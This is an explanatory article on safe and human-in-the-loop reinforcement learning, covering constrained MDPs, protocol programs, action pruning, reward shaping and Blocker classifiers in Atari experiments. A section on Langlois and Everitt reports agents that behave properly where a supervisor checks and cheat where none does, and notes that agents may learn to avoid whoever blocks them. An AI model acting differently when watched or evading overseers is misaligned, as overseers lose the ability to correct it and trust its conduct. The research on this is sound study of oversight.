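# Expert Human Input in Reinforcement Learning: Formal Models and a Joint Classification with Safe RL

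## Reinforcement learning, safety while learning, and the expert's role

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Engineers use it for game playing, robot control, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of chatbots. Because the agent learns from its own errors, RL is poorly suited to tasks in which some errors do lasting harm. Researchers in two fields work on this problem. Those in safe RL look for agents that perform well while limiting the harm they do during learning, in deployment, or both. Those in human-in-the-loop RL let a person correct, stop, advise or judge the agent. The fields overlap a good deal, but neither contains the other.

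### The Markov decision process

Suppose a household robot has to clear a kitchen table and load the dishwasher. At each time step, its sensors give it a state s, which includes the positions of the arm, plates and glasses and what the gripper holds. The robot chooses an action a, such as closing the gripper, and the kitchen changes to a new state s′. The robot also receives a reward r, a single number, such as +1 for each plate that reaches the dishwasher and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

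The standard model of this set-up is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a plate loaded 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a plate loaded now.

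The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s and following π.

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the same expectation with one change: the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards. Q* is the Q-function of the best policy. An agent that knew Q* would need nothing else, since it could simply take the action with the highest Q* in every state. But it starts out knowing neither T nor R, and has to estimate. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, does this with one small correction after every step:

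Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is a step size, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and what the robot just experienced.

### Why trial and error conflicts with safety

The correction applies to the action the robot has just taken. Suppose gripping a wine glass at full force shatters it. If the robot keeps its Q-values in a table, the entry for that action doesn't change until a glass has broken. With a neural network, the update also affects the values of similar states and actions, so the robot may learn something about wine glasses from shattering a tumbler, but it still has to shatter the tumbler. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, argue more generally that without prior knowledge, a model-free agent (one that learns no model of how its environment works)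 avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or something like it. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argue that in high-risk environments, avoiding such actions completely requires some knowledge that does not come from the agent's own interaction with the system.

The usual exploration methods do not help. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action it currently rates best most of the time and a random one with probability ε. If ε is 0.05 and one of ten available actions is harmful, the agent picks the harmful one by chance about once in 200 steps. These random picks continue even after the agent has learned that the action is harmful, as long as ε stays above zero.

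Even a very large penalty for harm may not stop an agent from causing more accidents after the first few. Saunders and colleagues tested penalties in three Atari games, giving the agent a negative reward for each outcome they labelled catastrophic. In two of the games, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode. Catastrophes became much rarer, but their rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the games. In Pong, they continued because the agent's network gradually lost what it had learned about catastrophes once it stopped causing them, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The agent then had to cause more catastrophes to relearn how to avoid them.

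Some accidents also prevent the agent from learning any further. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Much of RL theory sets such cases aside by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy and so can undo every mistake. Another common assumption is that somebody resets the agent at the start of each episode. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that trial-and-error algorithms work only where such assumptions rule out catastrophe. The assumptions may be harmless enough when a robot breaks glasses, since someone can sweep the floor and lay the table again, but they do not hold when it burns down the house.

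*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without these assumptions to agents whose value converges to the best achievable value in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that some neglected behaviour would earn more reward, so it has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that if the true environment also offers no path to near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. Because this applies to the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The definition of optimality allows this because it compares the agent with the best policy *from its present position*, and an agent stuck in a trap may be doing as well as anything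 in that trap could.

The theorem concerns the infinite limit and agents that exclude no computable environment in advance. It doesn't give an accident rate for a kitchen robot whose designers have given it some knowledge of kitchens, and every practical way around the problem brings in outside knowledge like this. A simulator lets the robot make mistakes virtually, but someone has to build it accurately, and Saunders and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for tasks that involve people. Recorded demonstrations give the robot a sensible starting policy, but García and Fernández warn that later exploration still leads it into states the demonstrations never covered. Training entirely on data collected beforehand, known as offline RL, poses no danger during training, provided that enough data exist. A person who watches or answers questions is another source of outside knowledge, and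 an unusual one because a person can respond to situations that nobody foresaw.

### Constrained MDPs and four claims about safety

García and Fernández define safe RL as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. The "and/or" leaves a lot open. The most common way of pinning it down is the constrained MDP, which adds to the reward a second signal, the cost c(s, a), and a limit ξ on its expected total:

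maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ

V_r is the expected discounted reward from the starting state, and V_c is the same quantity computed from costs. For the robot, c might be 1 whenever something breaks and 0 otherwise, with ξ = 0.1 per evening. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives an industrial example in which a controller must reach a target region and incurs a cost whenever the temperature exceeds a maximum.

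A constraint lets the designer set how much breakage is tolerable, while the algorithm searches for the exchange rate between plates loaded and glasses broken. If she subtracted breakages from the reward instead, she would have to fix that rate herself. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, maximises V_r − λ(V_c − ξ), raising the multiplier λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that the method is sensitive to the starting value of λ and to the learning rate.

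A constrained MDP defines a problem but does not specify what a solution must guarantee, or whether the guarantee covers training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven forms of constraint, some on averages and some that must hold with probability 1. It also separates algorithms that aim at safety after training from those that guarantee it during training as well. Four claims in particular are called safety, and readers easily confuse them.

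| Claim | Condition | What the robot may still do |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy respects a cost limit in expectation | V_c(π) ≤ ξ for the policy that training ends with | Break any number of glasses in training; afterwards, with ξ = 0.1, about one every ten evenings |
| The limit holds throughout learning | V_c(π) ≤ ξ for every policy used along the way | Break about one glass every ten evenings, from the first evening on |
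| The agent never takes a catastrophic action | (s, a) lies outside the catastrophic set at every step | Be slow, clumsy or wasteful |
| The total probability of catastrophe is bounded | P(catastrophe at any step of the run) ≤ δ | Cause a catastrophe, with probability at most δ |

A limit in expectation restricts only the average. A robot meets ξ = 0.1 if it breaks one glass every ten evenings, but also if it breaks ten glasses in a single evening out of a hundred. Algorithms often lack a proof that they meet even this modest limit. Wachi and colleagues list several of the best-known algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), as having no theoretical safety guarantee during or after training. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez say that CPO keeps to the constraints at every update, but that its approximations introduce errors. The disagreement is probably about whether to judge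 the idealised algorithm or the version people run.

Keeping the limit throughout learning is much harder, since the robot must respect it before it knows what breaks. Plaut and colleagues point to two algorithms that satisfy constraints unknown at the outset. These algorithms also rely on outside knowledge, because they assume a strictly safe policy to start from, periodic resets, and costs that the agent can observe.

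The claim that no catastrophic action ever occurs matches the strictest constraint in Wachi and colleagues' survey, a cost limit that holds at every step with probability 1, if a catastrophic action has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0. In practice, the cost function is hard to write down. Saunders and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a human overseer decide what counts as catastrophic. An action is catastrophic if the overseer would find it unacceptable in any situation, even from an agent that has only just begun to learn. For example, a driving instructor might let a new learner drive very slowly but would never accept her hitting a pedestrian.

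The last claim allows some chance of catastrophe but measures it over the whole run. Plaut and colleagues let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, so the probability of getting through T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. Keeping the overall risk small requires keeping the sum of the per-step risks small. Standard guarantees in online learning concern the average loss per step, which can approach zero even when catastrophe is almost certain. For example, if the risk at each step is 1/√T, the average risk goes to zero as the horizon T grows. But at T = 10,000 the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is 0.99 to the power 10,000, which is effectively zero.

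If the cost counts visits to unsafe states, without discounting, then the probability of at least one visit in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of visits. A limit of ξ = 0.001 on expected cost therefore caps the risk at one in a thousand per evening. Over a thousand evenings, the same reasoning gives a cap of 1, which does not constrain the risk. To hold the whole run to a 1% risk this way, the designer would need ξ = 0.00001. A limit that seems strict for one episode may therefore guarantee almost nothing over a long period of learning.

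### When a human is in the loop

Some researchers argue that every RL system already has a human in the loop. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that people currently supply the reward function and choose the states and actions. People also pick the problem and decide whether to deploy the result. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, take the same position and trace human involvement through four phases, from development to deployment. Both papers rightly object to treating the MDP as given. Taylor describes a simulated boat that got stuck collecting reward in a loop instead of completing its task. Similarly, if the person who writes the cost function forgets to include saucepans, the robot can satisfy all four safety claims and still ruin them.

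As a definition, though, this argument is too broad. It applies to nearly all machine learning, as Taylor says himself, and would count even a program that plays chess against itself with no one present. It is more useful to call RL human-in-the-loop only when a person's input affects the agent during learning, evaluation or use, beyond the initial design of the task. Taylor's own scheme draws much of this distinction, since it separates the decisions people must make before learning can begin from the help they may give to the agent's learning. Retzlaff and colleagues also write in one place that in human-in-the-loop RL "human input is integrated during the agent's learning process".

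Recent robotics papers use the term even more narrowly. In *BEE* (2026) it means an operator guiding the policy during online interaction, and in *UniIntervene++* (2026) human guidance consists of targeted interventions when exploration becomes "unsafe or unproductive".

The narrower definition gives us something to measure. A person in the loop can react to what the robot is about to do with the wine glass, while an engineer who only wrote the reward function beforehand cannot. We can therefore ask how many hours she has to watch, how often she errs, and what happens when she is away. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes a "human bottleneck" in which supervisors keep the robot safe, but their fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely it can be trained. Some cases are borderline. An engineer is designing the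 task when she first writes the reward function, but she is in the loop when she rewrites it after watching the robot carry one plate back and forth for reward.

The definition also keeps the two fields separate. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include a mechanism for human intervention in their definition of safe RL. This is sensible advice to an engineer, but it makes human oversight part of safety by definition. It seems better to leave open how much safety a given kind of human input adds. RL can be safe with nobody in the loop, for example when a cost function is written once, before training. An operator can also be in the loop without making anything safer, for example by taking the controls only because the robot is slow.

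An expert is someone whose knowledge of the task or its dangers reaches the agent. This person is also called an overseer, supervisor, mentor or teacher. An expert need not be highly skilled at the task. In the Atari experiments, the overseer only had to see a catastrophe coming and supply an action that averted it, which took no talent for the game. Experts can also make mistakes. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that human intervention guarantees zero violations only if we assume the human can always provide the right action.

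An expert can act on the learning process in five main ways. She can use a program to change the states the robot sees, the actions that reach its motors or the rewards it receives. She can block a single action and replace it, for example swapping a full-force grip for a gentler one. She can take over and steer the arm herself. This shows the robot what to do, and the timing of her takeover also signals that something was going wrong. She can rate or compare stretches of behaviour, from which an algorithm infers a reward or a constraint. Or she can wait for the robot to ask for help. She then doesn't have to watch it, but the robot has to detect when it faces something unfamiliar, such as a kind of glass it has never handled.

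## The expert as a program between agent and environment

An expert can change a robot's states, actions or rewards without knowing how it learns. To correct something inside the learner, such as a Q-value, she has to know which learning algorithm the robot runs, and her method may stop working when an engineer replaces that algorithm. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) proposed a framework that does not require this knowledge. All the expert's help passes through a *protocol program*, which sits between the agent and the environment.

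### The four components

The environment M is an MDP, and the agent observes its full state. The agent L is a function that takes a state and a reward and returns an action. It has a memory, so L can stand for any learning algorithm, whether it uses a table of Q-values or a deep network. The human H is also a function with a memory, and her inputs and outputs can be of any type. For example, the program might show her the history and the agent's proposed action, and she might return that action if she accepts it or a different one if she doesn't. Abel and colleagues assume that she roughly understands how the program will use her answers and that she is trying to help.

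The protocol program P receives the true state and reward from M and returns an action. It can first call L, H, both or neither, as many times as it needs. If P returns L(s, r), the result is ordinary RL. If it returns H(s, r), the human is in control. The design problem is to write a P that earns more discounted reward from M than L would earn alone, while using the human efficiently. Since P has the same inputs and outputs as L, an engineer can nest protocol programs, for example by putting one that adjusts rewards inside one that blocks dangerous actions.

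A program can alter states, actions, rewards or any combination of them, which gives seven families. Abel and colleagues name the three that alter only one of these (state manipulation, action pruning and reward shaping) and leave the combinations to future work. For the kitchen robot, the seven might look like this:

| Altered by the program | Example |
|---|---|
| States | Give the robot a list of objects and positions instead of camera images |
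| Actions | Turn a full-force grip into a gentler one |
| Rewards | Add a bonus when a plate gets closer to the dishwasher |
| States and actions | Label wine glasses as fragile and limit the force used on them |
| States and rewards | Give the list of objects and add the bonus |
| Actions and rewards | Refuse the full-force grip and charge a penalty for trying it |
| States, actions and rewards | Keep the robot in a simulated kitchen |

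Even the original paper uses the labels loosely. Its pruning program changes rewards as well as actions. A footnote lists training in simulation under state manipulation, although a simulator also supplies the rewards and keeps the agent's actions from affecting the real world.

### Blocking a move into lava

Abel and colleagues illustrate action pruning with a small grid. The agent moves one cell at a time. The goal pays +1, lava pits pay −200 and all other cells pay 0. Cell 33 lies next to a lava pit at cell 43. When the agent moves down from 34 to 33, the human sees no danger and the move goes ahead. Suppose it then tries to move right, into the lava. The program handles this in four steps:

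1. The agent proposes RIGHT in state 33.
2. The human judges the move unsafe, and the program sends nothing to the environment.
3. The program tells the agent that its new state is 33 and its reward is −200. From the agent's side, the move has looped back to where it started.
4. The program stores the pair (33, RIGHT), so that it can block the same move by itself next time.

Suppose a Q-learner's values all start at 0, with step size α = 0.5 and discount factor γ = 0.9. After the blocked move, its value for RIGHT in state 33 becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−200 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −100. An unprotected agent would have learned much the same thing by falling in. The protected agent gets no signal that anyone intervened, so it cannot tell whether the penalty came from the human or the environment.

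The penalty does not always have to be large. If the agent tries a blocked action once and then behaves as well as it can, it gets r_bad + γV*(s), where r_bad is the penalty and V*(s) is the best value it can achieve from s with the permitted actions. That is worse than choosing a best permitted action straight away whenever

r_bad < (1 − γ)V*(s).

In the lava grid, V* is positive wherever the agent can reach the goal. Even a penalty of 0 would leave the best policy unchanged there, because a blocked move only wastes time. But if every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is ten steps away, walking there has a return of about −6.5 with γ = 0.9. If a blocked move gives only −0.5, an agent that keeps trying to enter the lava forever gets −5, so it will prefer that to walking to the goal. A designer who doesn't know the values in advance therefore has good reason to set a very large penalty.

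This program ensures that the agent never executes any state–action pair on a given list in the real environment. This is the strict form of safety, in which no catastrophic action ever occurs, and it holds regardless of what the agent has learned. The program needs to store the list because, as Evans points out in *Modular ("agent-agnostic") Human-in-the-loop RL*, some algorithms keep trying catastrophic actions however often the human blocks them. An ε-greedy agent, for example, does so at random. With the list, the human can stop watching after the agent has tried each catastrophic action once.

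The guarantee depends heavily on the expert, who, Evans notes, must recognise a catastrophic action before its outcome and make no mistakes. The program also assumes that the environment stays unchanged while it sends no action. This is true of a grid, but a car at speed keeps moving when an action is withheld. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that a slow car can brake at the last second, but with a fast one the human would have to see the danger some time before the crash. No list can cover an environment with infinitely many states, so they suggest training a classifier on the expert's decisions to take over the blocking.

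### Changing rewards without changing the goal

In reward manipulation, the program passes the agent the true state and a reward that the human has altered, and it passes the agent's action to the environment unchanged. The human can supply the entire reward by scoring what the agent does, or add hints to an existing reward, which is called reward shaping.

Hints added to the reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 bicycle-riding experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It ended up riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a simpler example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on reward shaping. Four positions in a row lead to a goal with a reward of 100, and every move has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for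 each forward move, moving forward gives 2 and moving back gives −1. A round trip therefore gives 1, so without discounting the agent collects more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard remedy. The designer assigns each state a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward the difference

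F = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

If the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move gains 3 and a backward move loses 3. A round trip then still loses 2 overall, as it did without hints.

The general argument adds up the discounted hints over a run of T steps. Each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and the two cancel. Only the ends remain:

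F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

As T grows, the first term on the right goes to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and φ is bounded. This leaves −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent cannot change it. The hints therefore shift the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Shaping also changes the optimal Q-values from Q*(s, a) to Q*(s, a) − φ(s), which subtracts the same number from every action in a given state and leaves their order unchanged. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action. Designers usually set it to zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more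 about the environment.

An expert can use φ to pass on her estimate of each state's value. Klassen notes that if φ equals the true optimal value V*, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of 0, which would make learning easy. For a Q-learner with a table, shaping has the same effect on behaviour as starting the table at φ instead of 0, provided that the agent chooses its actions greedily or ε-greedily. The expert can thus set the agent's initial value estimates from outside the agent. Bahrpeyma warns that this equivalence may not carry over to neural networks. The expert can also revise φ during training, as long as the program uses the same version when the agent arrives in a state and when it next leaves. Bahrpeyma stresses that this condition preserves the ranking of policies but does not determine whether the agent learns faster or slower.

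Abel and colleagues observe that for any shaping function, some protocol program produces the same rewards. This is correct, but some shaping methods also change how the agent chooses actions, which a protocol program cannot do. For example, an expert may give hints about actions through a potential φ(s, a). According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the shaped Q-values are then Q*(s, a) − φ(s, a), and the agent has to add φ(s, a) back when it chooses. If the best action is worth 10, another is worth 9, and the expert gives a potential of 2 to the best action and 0 to the other, the shaped values are 8 and 9. Without the correction, a hint that favours the better action eventually makes the agent prefer the worse one.

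### Training in simulation

Here the program contains a simulator M*, with its own transition probabilities and rewards. The agent proposes an action, the simulator computes the next state and reward, and the program records the exchange and returns the result to the agent, without sending anything to the real environment M. After each round the human looks at the record, and when she decides the agent is ready, the program connects the agent to M.

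Her judgement is thus the only safeguard between the simulated kitchen and the real one. Evans warns that even in an accurate simulator, catastrophes may be too rare for the agent to learn much about them. But he expects that filling the simulator with catastrophes would produce a "timid paranoiac". He suggests using the simulated catastrophes to train a separate program to recognise them, which could then block catastrophes in the real world.

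### What an approximate expert can guarantee

An expert rarely knows exactly which actions are bad. Abel and colleagues suppose that she has an approximate Q-function, Q_H, which is never off by more than β:

|Q*(s, a) − Q_H(s, a)| ≤ β for every state and action.

In each state, the program keeps every action whose Q_H is within 2β of the highest and blocks the rest. This has two consequences, which follow from a few inequalities.

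It never blocks a best action. Let a* be a best action and b the action that the expert rates highest. She underrates a* by at most β, a* is at least as good as b, and she overrates b by at most β. Therefore

Q_H(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − β ≥ Q*(s, b) − β ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 2β,

and a* stays in. It also never admits an action that is more than 4β worse than the best. If an action a survives, then

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_H(s, a) − β ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 3β ≥ Q_H(s, a*) − 3β ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 4β.

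The 2β margin is thus just wide enough to protect the best action when the expert makes the largest errors allowed.

Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the agent's current policy L_t satisfies V^{L_t}(s_t) ≥ V*(s_t) − 4β at every time t, but this does not follow from their proof. The proof limits only the loss from a single choice, because Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a *once* and acting optimally from then on. A policy can make the same poor choice at every step, so the losses can add up.

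An example with one state and two actions shows that the loss can exceed the stated bound. Both actions lead back to the same state. One earns 1 per step and the other 0.8, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.05. Earning 1 forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the good action has Q* = 10. Taking the poor action once and the good one ever after gives 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Suppose the expert rates the good action at 9.95 and the poor one at 9.85, each off by exactly 0.05. The poor action is within 2β = 0.1 of the top rating, so the program keeps it. An agent that always takes it earns 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The loss is therefore 2.0, while the stated bound is 4β = 0.2.

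The correct bound for a whole policy is 4β/(1 − γ), which is exactly 2.0 here. Each step loses at most 4β, so the discounted losses sum to at most 4β(1 + γ + γ² + …). At γ = 0.99, the policy's loss can be 100 times the loss from a single choice. Losses accumulate the same way in an older result. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee proved that a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if the estimates are within ε of the truth. An expert who always took her own top-rated action would therefore have half the pruned agent's worst-case loss. The case for pruning is that the agent can go on to learn the best policy, which the expert does not know. Evans's slides give the pruning result only for single actions, where it is correct.

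The difference matters a great deal for safety. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that reduces value by 200, and is otherwise as good as the best action. Its Q-value is only 0.2 below the best, so with β = 0.05 the program may allow it. An agent that takes it a thousand times has about a 63% chance of disaster. Pruning with an approximate Q-function reliably removes actions that are very bad in expectation, but it can leave in small risks that the agent takes repeatedly. Pruning also requires the expert's estimates to be accurate to within β everywhere, including in states that neither she nor the agent has seen.

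### The Catcher and Taxi experiments

Abel and colleagues tested pruning in two simple domains, with a program standing in for the human in both. One, Catcher, is a simplified version of Pong in which the agent moves a paddle. The game has no catastrophes of its own, so they added a speed limit for the paddle and a large negative reward for breaking it. For the agent, they used an open-source implementation of Trust Region Policy Optimization, a widely used deep RL algorithm, and treated it as a black box. The program standing in for the human blocked any action that would exceed the limit.

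Over 16 trials of 400,000 actions each, the protected agent did much better early on, and the gap narrowed as the unprotected agent learned to slow down. By the end the two performed about equally well, but the unprotected agent's total return was around five times worse. The authors call this unsurprising, since only the unprotected agent could incur the penalty. It is more informative that blocking did not seem to harm learning, even though the protected agent kept seeing its paddle fail to respond.

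The Taxi experiment used pruning to speed up learning. A taxi on a 10 × 10 grid had to pick up one passenger and bring them to their destination. Whenever the agent tried to drop the passenger off anywhere else, the program kept it in the same state and gave it a reward of −0.01. If a taxi can leave its passenger in any cell, there are about 100 × 101 = 10,100 combinations of taxi and passenger positions. With these drop-offs blocked, the passenger can only be at the starting point, in the taxi or at the destination, which leaves at most 300 combinations.

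Pruning substantially raised total reward for Q-learning with ε = 0.2 and helped R-MAX even more. R-MAX explores very thoroughly because it assumes that any state-action pair it has not tried often enough yields the maximum reward, so a smaller space greatly reduces the exploration it has to do. With pruning, it effectively solved the task within a few episodes. The pruning rule came from someone who already knew the task, so the experiment shows how much correct advice helps two quite different learners, but not whether a person could supply that advice reliably or how long they would have to watch.

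### The cost of a black box

The framework lets an engineer change the learning algorithm without rewriting the expert's program. This is useful because researchers try many algorithms on a hard problem, and adapting an advice scheme to each takes substantial effort. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that doesn't know about the protocol cannot ask the human informative questions and has no model of how she arrives at her advice. They also note that she cannot fit her advice to the agent, because she doesn't know what it already believes or how it explores.

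Later experiments suggest that controlling an agent from outside can make learning much harder, even when the program only blocks actions. Such a program can refuse an action and give the agent a penalty. An engineer with access to the agent can instead set the probability of a forbidden action to zero before the agent chooses, which is called masking. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared the two methods. Masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that only received penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

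A black box also limits what the agent can learn from a correction. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an option in which the agent records the executed safe action and the resulting reward as its own experience. The interface of L doesn't allow this, because the agent receives only states and rewards and must attribute whatever follows to the action it proposed.

### What later work did with the framework

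Any agent can run behind a protocol program, but different agents respond to it differently. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) describe the approach of Abel and colleagues as a wrapper around an inner agent. They study how different inner agents react when the executed action differs from the one they chose. To do this, they add to the MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

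In one experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. The reward is flawed because cheating always earns one point more than doing the task properly, 1 instead of 0 in simulation and 3 instead of 2 in reality. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If it cheats there, she aborts the real run and the agent loses 3 points. Q-learning chose the real task with a policy of cheating in both settings, so the supervisor kept aborting the real run. A version of Sarsa, an algorithm that learns from the actions it executes, settled on the simulated task, where nobody checked for cheating. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, behaved properly in simulation and cheated in reality. Each algorithm's final behaviour was the same in all 100 runs.

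The algorithms behave differently because they optimise different things. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever modified its actions, provided that it observes which action was executed and keeps trying every action in every state. It therefore has no incentive to evade the supervisor. They consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, even though it earns less, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

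This indifference depends on what the program reports. In the lava grid, the agent sees its proposed action followed by a penalty, so the block looks like part of the environment, and even a Q-learner learns to avoid it. That is useful near lava, but the agent may also learn to avoid the person who issues the blocks. Whoever writes the protocol program therefore influences whether the agent adapts to interventions or ignores them, and needs to know something about the learning algorithm.

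*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020) includes advisers who edit Q-values directly or temporarily raise the exploration rate when the agent keeps repeating itself. Protocol programs allow neither, because they treat the agent as a black box. Saunders and colleagues, including two of the researchers who introduced protocol programs, had a person block the agent's actions and trained a program to imitate her.

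Robotics researchers still cite the framework, for example in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), but some of their systems use human input in ways the original interface does not allow. In HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system described in *UniIntervene++*, the operator's corrections go straight into the memory from which the robot learns. *UniIntervene++* itself gives much of the human's role to a second learning agent, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control. That agent learns alongside the robot's policy, and a person can still take over as a last resort.

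## Blocking catastrophic actions

A protocol program can keep a robot from taking dangerous actions, but someone has to list those actions first. A person can block actions by hand instead, but cannot keep watching for the millions of frames that a deep RL agent needs. In *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (January 2017), Evans proposed training a classifier to take over from the human, and named efficiency and robust generalisation as two problems with the idea. Later that year, Saunders and colleagues tried it on three Atari games and encountered both problems.

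### Training the Blocker

In the human intervention RL (HIRL) scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the human sees the current state s and the agent's proposed action a at every time step. She lets the action through unless she judges it catastrophic, in which case she sends a safe action a* to the environment instead and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward. In the experiments, either the human named a standard replacement in advance, or the program refused the action and made the agent choose again, as in action pruning. The researchers did not train a network to choose a*.

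Each decision by the human overseer produces a labelled example, which records the state, the proposed action and whether the human blocked it. The researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict the label. Once the Blocker does well on held-out examples, it replaces the human and oversees the agent permanently, because the agent may still try a catastrophic action at random or after forgetting what it learned. The same Blocker can oversee other agents, so researchers comparing several learning algorithms need the human only once.

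The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A false positive blocks a harmless action, which usually just slows the agent down, while a false negative allows a catastrophe. Since the goal was to avoid every catastrophe, the researchers chose the threshold to eliminate false negatives and accepted more false positives. For example, if the threshold is 0.05 and the scores are accurate probabilities, the Blocker always blocks an action that scores 0.06, even though such actions are harmless 94% of the time. A threshold this low may leave the agent too few actions to learn the task, so the researchers suggest starting very low and raising the threshold until the agent can learn.

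### The three Atari games

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. Two of them acted as overseers, slowing the games down and blocking actions by hand for 4.5 hours. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
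| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, so eliminating them in Pong and Space Invaders is a real achievement. Blocking did not seem to hamper learning. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate by a factor of fifty, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames, or 1,600 times in a run of 16 million.

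The researchers also tested the Pong Blocker on agents it had not been trained with, including agents with different networks, one with a different learning algorithm, and one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and the agents still mastered the game. This is encouraging, but the Pong catastrophe depends only on the height of the paddle, and a very small network was enough to learn it.

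### Why penalties alone did not work

Agents that received penalties but had no Blocker never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues attributed this to catastrophic forgetting. Chance is another plausible explanation, because the agent samples its actions from its policy's probabilities and might sometimes enter the forbidden zone by accident.

To tell the two apart, the researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still *tried* to enter the zone. They switched off the randomness and the learning separately:

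| Choice of actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| Random | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate of attempted catastrophic actions. Stopping the learning but keeping the randomness cut the rate by three quarters, and stopping both brought it to zero. Most of the attempts were therefore due to forgetting, with a few due to chance. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

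Turning off learning is a poor remedy because it stops the agent from improving and risks freezing the network while its policy is bad.

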